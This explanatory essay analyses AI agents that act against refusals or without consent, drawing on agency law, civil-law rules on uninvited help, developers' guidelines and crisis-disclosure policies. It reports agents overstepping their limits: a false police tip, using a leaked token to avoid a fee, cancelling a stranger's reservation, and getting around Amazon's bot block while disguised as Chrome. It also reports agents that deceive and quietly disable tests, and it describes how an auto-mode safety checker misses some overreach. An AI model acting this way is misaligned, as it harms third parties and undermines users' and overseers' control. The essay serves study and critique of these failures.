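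Anthropic hadn't refused the act in advance, and its list of prohibitions didn't mention it. That omission didn't imply permission, because every item on the list was there to stop a test from affecting the outside world, and a false statement to homicide detectives plainly does that. An agent that considered the purpose of the list would have left the form alone or asked.

Even clear permission from Anthropic would not have been enough, because the false tip also affected the police. A public tip form is meant only for people who think they know something. Anthropic could no more accept a false tip on behalf of the police than the person in Manson's example could let a stranger take someone else's car.

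The two cases also need different remedies. Anthropic could prevent another false tip by adding a line about forms to its instructions, although it can't list everything an agent might do on a random web page. The agent on the government site may already have had an instruction to stop, in which case a clearer one might help only if the agent had misunderstood the first.

Anthropic's report also includes refusals in the form of a price or a technical restriction. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token (a kind of digital key) from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database "without paying the fee". A fee is a conditional refusal, because people may not have the data unless they pay. Leaving the token where anyone could find it was an oversight by the agency and did not amount to an offer of free access.

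### A stranger on a gym waitlist

Some agents harm people who never had a chance to refuse. In August 2026, an Australian named Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book him a place in a popular gym class. TechSpot reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking system that let it reserve classes weeks before booking opened. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

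The agent replied that the system had "zero authorization checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, so Andrew was now third. When Andrew asked it to undo the change, the agent said it couldn't add the person back.

Nobody had told the agent to leave that person's place alone, so it did not override an express refusal. But it also had no grounds to presume consent. People join a waitlist because they want a place, so the stranger's name at the top was good evidence that they would object to losing their place. Andrew couldn't consent for them, and the gym's failure to block the cancellation did not give anyone permission to make it.

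Andrew had also only asked whether the agent *could* move him up. The agent could have described the flaw without using it, and Andrew could then have decided what to do or told the gym. Instead, it "tested" the flaw by taking an action that would harm someone if it worked. In Lim and Neo's experiments, agents sometimes changed files when a user had only asked a question. The consequences were worse here because one person's question led the agent to act against someone else who knew nothing about the conversation.

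### A catalogue of 44 incidents

A single incident can't show whether agents generally tend to overstep. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue apparently published by METR, which tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". Its compilers collected the cases for a report on AI risks covering February to March 2026, and add new ones as they find them.

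| Where the incidents came from | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, which describe new models and their tests | 21 |
| The compilers' own tests of models that companies shared with them | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported incidents anonymously | 2 |

The compilers score each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level the agent stays within its task, and at the highest it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each level, partly by judging how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing.

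Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so the compilers think routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

The catalogue is good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their permission and mislead people about it, but its total is a poor measure of how often they act after a refusal. An agent can act against a user's intention when the user has said nothing, as the agent that sent the police tip did. The scoring is also open to some doubt, because Claude Opus 4.7 helped grade seven incidents from its own system card, and the compilers admit that public reports often contain too little information to grade easily.

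Readers also can't use the catalogue to compare companies. Nearly half the incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, but that may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures, and a company that published nothing would appear to have none. The compilers judged more than 100 solutions in their own tests to be cheating, and chose 18 for the catalogue because they found them interesting. They left out tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the list more realistic. They say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

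### How often agents ignore a refusal

Incident lists can't show how often AI agents act against refusals, because they include only some of the refusals that agents ignored and leave out the ones they obeyed, which people rarely report. The total number of refusals matters because 100 ignored refusals would be 1% of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a million.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as one incident. The 19 visa applications from August might reflect 19 separate decisions to submit a form, or one faulty test that ran 19 times. Counting them separately would make agents look much less reliable than counting them as one incident.

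A better approach is to check every session in a large, ordinary set for misbehaviour. Zhang (2026) did this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, using about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the AI oversight lab where Zhang works. A language model judged each session against written criteria. One behaviour it checked for was weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main version of a project without authorization.

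The judge found severe cases of this in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions (about 95) and in 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions. This difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what, so there may be no single rate for "real use". Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each handled a different set of tasks.

These figures also don't measure how often agents ignored refusals, since users had often said nothing about the monitoring or review. Researchers could measure that rate, at least for coding, by using the same method to find every session in which a user said no to something and counting how often the agent did it anyway.

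Incidents from tests may also be a poor guide to everyday use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, although models might be expected to behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

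The reason may be that the models misjudged the purpose of the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose changed its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose changed them in the other. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction it would respect in real work. If so, the form incidents, which happened during tests, could make agents look worse than they usually are.

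The records also miss some incidents, which makes agents look better than they are. Anthropic took more than ten weeks to find the false police tip, even though it kept records of the test. Most users have no one checking their agent's records, and a user who gets the result he wanted may never ask how the agent got it. According to Cross, a White House task force has since told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. That could make public lists more complete, but companies can only disclose the incidents they notice.

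### What an incident can reveal about motive

An agent's own explanation of why it ignored a refusal is weak evidence. One reader replied to bretonium's post that he had angrily told his agent never again to "force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of a project. The agent apologised for "a destructive action I should not have taken without explicit permission". This apology is weak evidence that the agent had known better, because an agent that had simply made a mistake would probably have given an angry user the same reply.

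The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is more useful, though it may not reflect what caused the action. Zhang found agents that reasoned they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. These agents had at least identified the objection, so they probably didn't act out of ignorance.

A company's interpretation of its own incidents needs similar caution. Anthropic attributes most of its incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish a task. This fits the agent that avoided the fee better than it fits the police tip, because nothing stopped the model in the police case from choosing a different example task. Anthropic thinks that model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who welcomed the disclosures, told TechCrunch that they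 show the need for independent verification.

After an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic put two newer models in a simulated copy of the same situation. The newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at rates that concerned the company. Each time, they first stated that the environment was simulated, so the experiment can't show whether they would have held back if they had thought it was real.

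Replaying bretonium's session would avoid much of this difficulty, because a request to change some code is ordinary and gives an agent little reason to suspect a test. Researchers could stop the recorded session just before the agent acted, then continue it 100 times with any notice about build mode left in and 100 times with it removed. If the agent went ahead only when it saw the notice, the software's mode switch would be the cause. They could then replace "no" with "No, don't implement the plan." If the agent still went ahead, it would be hard to argue that it had only misread a one-word answer.

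None of these incidents appears to involve an agent acting for the good of the person who refused. The coding agent was carrying out its own plan, and the gym agent helped Andrew at a stranger's expense. This is weak evidence that agents never override people for their own good, because such cases would be especially likely to go unreported. If the ill woman's agent told her brother and he started calling more often, she might think he had heard from a friend. If she found out and was glad, she would have little reason to report it.

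## Legal duties and developers' rules for agents acting for others

A client whose solicitor or estate agent ignores her refusal can rely on rules that courts have developed over centuries. There is little law specifically about software agents yet, so lawyers start from the rules for human agents. The companies that make software agents add written instructions and technical controls.

### What an agent may do for its principal

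The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as a buyer whom a gallery sends to an auction. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, she has "actual authority" if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the gallery has told or shown her that it wants her to act that way. Section 2.02 extends her authority to acts necessary or incidental to achieving the gallery's aims, as she reasonably understands them.

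In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai give the example of a man who tells his agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100 and to make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. If the Postal Service has been unreliable, the agent may pay UPS $95 instead of paying the Postal Service $75, because the man left the choice of carrier to her, even though he never mentioned UPS. If she spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

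This rule lets agents fill silences by inference, but a known objection limits their authority, even if the agent is a machine that predicts people's wishes very accurately. Under section 2.02, an agent who knows what her principal meant has to go by that meaning. If he has told her "no more than $100", she can't reasonably believe that he wants her to spend $150, even if she is sure he would agree once he knew more about couriers. She can call him and ask, but until he agrees, section 8.09 requires her to follow his lawful instructions.

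An agent also owes her principal loyalty, which Riedl and Desai describe as a duty to act only for his benefit. The Restatement treats loyalty and obedience as separate duties, and she has to fulfil both, even if she thinks disobeying him would serve his real interests. The duty of loyalty forbids her to buy goods for $9,000, bill him $10,000 and keep the difference, but it doesn't give her any authority that he withheld.

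Two other doctrines come closer to supporting an agent that acts before asking. Under section 47 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, an agent who meets an unforeseen situation and can't reach her principal may do what she reasonably thinks necessary to prevent a substantial loss. This applies only if the principal's instructions don't cover the situation. The woman who told her assistant agent not to tell her brother that she was ill did cover it, unless something has happened that she hadn't considered at all.

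The other doctrine is ratification. If a principal approves an unauthorised act afterwards, the law generally treats it as authorised from the start, much as Chwang thinks consent can work. But the principal must know the important facts when he approves, and he is free to refuse. The agent also can't hold him to an approval he gave only to avoid a loss. If the buyer brings home a painting that the gallery had told her not to buy, the gallery may decide to keep it, but until it does, she has simply broken her instructions.

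None of this applies directly to software. The Restatement's official comments treat a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so it can't legally be an agent. It also can't pay the extra $50. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore use agency law to identify harms, then look for ways to prevent them in software. One is the API, the interface through which another company's computers accept particular requests from a program. A shop's API can reject an order that exceeds a spending limit, so the limit doesn't have to rely on fear of having to pay, as it partly does with a human agent.

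### Uninvited help in civil-law countries

English judges have traditionally had little sympathy for people who help without being asked. In 1886 Lord Justice Bowen said that you cannot "confer a benefit upon a man against his will". Germany and many other civil-law countries are more sympathetic and have special rules for someone who manages another person's affairs without authority.

Suppose a man sees water running out under the door of his neighbour's flat while she is on holiday, and he calls a plumber. Under section 677 of the German Civil Code, he must act as her interests require, taking into account her actual or presumed will. Section 681 requires him to tell her as soon as he can and to wait for her decision unless waiting would be dangerous. If his help serves her interests and matches her will, section 683 entitles him to recover what he paid the plumber.

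The law treats him differently if she had told him to stay out of the flat whatever happened. Her presumed will matters only when nobody can tell what she actually wants, and German lawyers generally accept that a known wish prevails even if it is foolish. Under section 678, a helper who should have realised that she would object has to pay for any resulting damage, even if he was careful. He would have to pay, for example, if the plumber cracked a tile through nobody's fault. Georgette Malette won her case against Dr Shulman for a similar reason, since he had treated her carefully but against the instructions on her card.

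Under Section 680, someone who steps in to protect another person from imminent danger is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. This excuses clumsy help, such as breaking an expensive door when a cheap window would have done, but it doesn't let the helper treat a refusal as permission.

Section 679 sets a refusal aside in two situations. One is when the person would otherwise fail to perform a duty of public interest in time, such as securing a wall that is about to fall on a pavement. The other is when he would fail to meet a legal duty to support someone, such as his child. Both exceptions mainly protect other people. The law disregards the wall owner's objection rather than presuming that he wanted help, and section 683 requires him to pay the helper.

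The hardest case for these rules is a man who jumps into a river to die. A passer-by ruins her coat pulling him out and asks him to pay for it. Many German lawyers think she should be able to claim, but they disagree about why. Some extend section 679 to cover him, which overrides his refusal. Others hold that his refusal doesn't count because he wasn't deciding freely. The first argument has become harder to defend since 2020, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to a self-determined death. The second is often true of people in a crisis, but someone has to show that it was true of this man.

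The *Draft Common Frame of Reference*, a model civil code that European legal scholars published in 2009, has no legal force but states the conditions more exactly. Under Book V, a helper needs a "reasonable ground for acting". He has none if he knew, or should have known, that his help was against the person's wishes, or if he had a reasonable opportunity to find out what she wanted and didn't take it. As in German law, there is a narrow exception for someone who performs another person's duty when an overriding public interest urgently requires it.

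A human helper can easily satisfy the duty to find out what someone wants when that person is a neighbour hiking in the mountains. An AI agent would find the duty much harder to satisfy without asking, because it can usually send a message in a second and often has years of correspondence to search for an earlier refusal. Book V also covers a helper who had no reasonable ground for acting if the person he helped approves without undue delay, but he takes the risk that she won't.

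One rule in German law, section 665, is more favourable to acting against an instruction. It lets a person who has accepted a task, as an assistant has, depart from his instructions if he may assume that the principal would approve if she knew the facts. This is close to presuming consent despite a refusal, since an instruction not to do something is still an instruction. Suppose a collector tells her assistant to sell a drawing, but on no account to a certain dealer, because she believes he is bankrupt. An hour before the sale closes, the assistant learns that the dealer is solvent and offering twice as much as anyone else.

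Even when section 665 lets an assistant depart from an instruction, he must first tell his principal and wait for her decision, unless waiting would be risky. He must also rely on facts she didn't know. The ill woman's agent can't do that, because she already knew the facts that matter. An agent's disagreement with its principal about what is good for her is not a new fact. If the agent learned something she didn't know, such as that the illness was inherited and her brother might have it, section 665 would require a human assistant in its place to tell her first.

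### A user's yes and Amazon's no

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns a refusal by someone other than the user. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes pictures of what the user sees on Amazon and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions on what to do next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

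Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of what followed. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser and asked Perplexity to identify its agents openly, but Perplexity refused. Amazon then put up a technical block, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around it.

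Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She wrote that Comet accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. A customer may let an agent use her account, but she can't give Amazon's permission for it to use Amazon's servers. This matches Manson's point that nobody can give permission on behalf of someone else.

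On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use an AI browser into criminals. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but it refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

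The court did not hold that a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The judges also limited the ruling to this statute and this assistant. Ropes & Gray point out that the result might differ for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, and that websites can still sue for breach of contract. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the CFAA. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the company accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

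Amazon has taken that route. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the stores where Muse can shop.

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also argues that disguised agents endanger customers' data and may miss the best price or delivery option. In its request to the Ninth Circuit, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon said website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong.

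Perplexity answers that only its users access Amazon. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity also accuses Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and its chance to "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. The appeals court was somewhat sympathetic, writing that banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice". Goldman argues that if every website could attach legal consequences to its preferences, people would have to research whether they were allowed to do ordinary things online. But Goldman also recognizes that Amazon had stated its wishes very clearly, and that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

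The main disagreement is over how much Amazon is entitled to refuse. A shop may turn away a customer's dog, but few people think it may forbid her to bring a shopping list that a friend wrote. An assistant that only does what the customer could do by clicking is more like the list. Amazon's case is stronger when an agent does something a customer doesn't, such as posing as a different browser after Amazon has asked it to identify itself. Riedl and Desai note that agency law has disclosure rules so that others can decide whether to deal with the principal. Perplexity could reply that Amazon wants agents to identify themselves mainly so it can block them.

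Perplexity argues that it never needed Amazon's consent, a claim that a judge can test against a statute or a contract. Nobody in the case claims that Amazon would have consented if it had understood the product better. A claim about what Amazon really wanted would be much harder to test that way.

Many websites state a similar refusal in a file called robots.txt, which asks automated visitors not to access certain parts of the site. Programs can ignore it. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported that it had set up new sites whose files barred all bots, then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity described their contents. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a visitor posing as Chrome accessed the sites instead. ChatGPT stopped when given the same refusal. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own,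 and that fetching a page because a user asked about it is different from crawling the web.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that the share of AI bot visits that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% by mid-2025. Both companies sell protection against bots, so they have an interest in such findings. The figures also mix crawlers that collect data in bulk with agents that do tasks for users. They mostly measure what developers programmed their software to do, unlike the experiment in which GPT-4o read a notice barring agents and usually continued anyway.

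### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should treat the people they work for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug would probably like to hear about the others, so Claude should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The constitution also says Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

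If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may say so but should then do it her way. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an assistant that thinks a user's plan conflicts with her long-term goals should mention this briefly and, once she understands the concern, respect her decision. For longer jobs, the 2025 version introduced an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers matters such as which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. Under both documents, an agent that reaches a conclusion its user hasn't should tell her and let her decide.

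The *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution differ in how firmly they exclude the user's own good as a reason to disobey. The *Model Spec* forbids a model to pursue goals that don't follow from its instructions, such as enforcing laws or morality. A model that told the woman's brother about her illness for her own good would be pursuing such a goal. The constitution tells Claude not to be paternalistic and recognises a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", which plainly include who knows about her illness. But it also asks Claude to balance her autonomy against her long-term wellbeing, so her wellbeing could in principle outweigh her autonomy, as in the off-switch models.

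Askell and colleagues defend this reliance on judgment. They argue that rules are predictable and hard to argue around but fail in unforeseen situations, and that a model that follows a narrow rule mechanically may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. They accept that firm rules are better when errors are very costly or when there is reason to doubt the model's judgment. The earlier calculations suggest that an agent's judgment is worst just after someone refuses, which supports a firm rule for those cases.

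The constitution does have something close to a firm rule about being stopped. Claude should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop, even if it is confident in its reasoning. This is because its training is imperfect and may have left it with mistaken views it can't detect. The instruction to stop therefore works much like one of Raz's exclusionary reasons. However, the constitution adds that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say, so it isn't clear how far the rule protects an ordinary user's "no".

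Another of its safety rules is that Claude should not take high-stakes actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. A predicted refusal is therefore enough to rule out such an action, but no matching rule lets Claude override a prohibition because it predicts consent. English law on organ donation is lopsided in the same way.

Claude should give weight to third parties' interests, but only principals can give it instructions. This is sensible because otherwise any web page could take control of an agent. Under this rule, when a colleague asks people to leave her folder alone, Claude has to treat her request as evidence about her interests and rights and judge how much it matters. The user's wishes can't settle that, because a principal's authority "never supersedes the law", as Riedl and Desai put it.

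These documents describe the companies' aims. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour may not always match them, and it didn't in several of the tests and incidents already described.

### Proceeding without asking, and blocking in software

An agent also receives instructions from the product it runs in. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, was annoyed that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept going in directions he hadn't approved. He found a paragraph in its hidden instructions stating that the user "is not watching in real time" and can't answer questions, although he was sitting at his computer. The agent was to "proceed without asking" on reversible actions that followed from the original request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. The paragraph appears only under some settings. His work account didn't seem to use it, though the program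 there also contained the text.

The instruction covers silence and does not tell the agent to ignore a refusal. It is also sensible, because an agent that asked about every small edit would be tiresome, and a user back from lunch may be annoyed to find that it spent the hour waiting for approval. If a programmer can undo a change with one command, presuming that she would accept it does little harm.

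But the instruction relies on the user being unreachable, the same condition that allows a doctor to treat an unconscious patient or a neighbour to call a plumber. Telling an agent that the user can't answer, when she can, removes the main reason not to presume her consent. In his replacement instructions, Milco wrote that the user is watching and that "Reversibility confers no mandate". Reversibility is also a poor guide outside programming. The woman's agent could delete its message to her brother, but he would still know what it said.

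Permission systems use separate software that can stop an act whatever the agent has concluded. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of these requests, and over time many stop reading them. An approval given without reading the request is weak evidence that the user wanted the act. Some users turn the requests off, which removes this check.

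Auto mode is a compromise in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. That model treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and asking "can we fix this?" isn't permission to make the fix. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the second model blocks the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

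The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but the software removes anything the agent has written to justify them. Anthropic did this so that the agent couldn't persuade the checker with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". This is a good safeguard against an agent that explains refusals away, because the checker sees the refusal without the explanation. The system also checks tasks when one agent hands them to another. An instruction from the first agent looks to a sub-agent as if it came from the user, so a limit could easily get lost, as Mary Schloendorff's refusal did.

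Blocked agents are told to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the checker let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something as consent that wasn't. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake when it treated a patient's consent for one clinic as consent for another.

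To save time, auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without going through the checker, because users can review and reverse such edits. If bretonium's agent had been running in auto mode, it could have edited his project files after his "no" without being checked. Anthropic designed the system to catch dangerous acts, but a user may have just forbidden a harmless one.

To enforce a refusal, the software would have to store it as its own restriction. When the woman says "don't tell my brother", for example, her email program could refuse to send him anything about her health until she lifts the restriction herself. This would be clumsy, because it might block a harmless message about her dentist and wouldn't stop the agent from telling his wife. But the restriction would work even if the agent forgot her instruction or decided to override it.

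### A user in danger who wants nobody told

Someone may tell a chatbot that she is thinking of suicide before she tells anyone else, and she may ask it to keep this secret. The company that runs the chatbot needs a justification if it contacts her family anyway.

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT directs such users to helplines and other support. Human reviewers look at conversations involving threats to other people, and may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The GMC makes the same distinction for doctors.

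OpenAI announced a stricter policy for teenagers that September. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that for teenagers the company put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Later that month the company launched parental controls. With these controls, if reviewers see signs of acute distress, they alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, unless the parent has opted out.

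OpenAI has also considered letting users choose a person whom ChatGPT could contact in a severe crisis. In December 2025, Anthropic said it showed users at risk a banner with links to crisis services. Claude's constitution requires it to give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if a business using Claude has told it to stick to other subjects.

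| Policy | Who learns of the danger | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, adults at risk of suicide | No one outside the company | Respect for the user's privacy |
| OpenAI, threats to other people | Possibly the police | Override, to protect others |
| OpenAI, users under 18 | Parents, or the authorities if parents can't be reached | Override, for the user's own safety |
| OpenAI, contact chosen by the user (proposal) | That person | Consent given in advance |
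| Anthropic, users at risk | No one, but the user sees crisis services | No disclosure to justify |

None of these policies rests on presumed consent. OpenAI's rule for teenagers comes closest, since it allows the company to pass on a secret for the good of the person who confided it. But OpenAI decided that a teenager's safety matters more than her privacy, without claiming that she would want her parents to know. It also announced the policy, so that teenagers and parents could know about it beforehand and critics could object to it.

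Teenagers have reasons to object to ChatGPT alerting their parents. Some are in danger from their parents, and others will stop confiding in ChatGPT once they know it may alert someone. The argument for alerting parents anyway is that they are normally responsible for their children and can't help with a danger they don't know about. That argument depends on the user being a child, so it would not justify telling an adult user's brother.

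The problem is different when a user has chosen a contact in advance. Suppose a man names his sister and then, during a crisis, begs ChatGPT not to call her. His earlier choice is now a kind of self-binding directive, and the company would need to know whether he meant it to apply even if he later objected. The easiest time to ask him is when he names her. The company could offer a box, unticked by default, labelled "Contact her even if I object at the time".

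European data protection law gives companies little room to presume consent. It allows a company to use sensitive data, including health information, without consent to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person the data describes is physically or legally incapable of consenting. If the ill woman collapsed, this exception might allow an agent's developer to pass her details to an ambulance crew. It would not apply while she was awake, able to decide and asking that her brother not be told.
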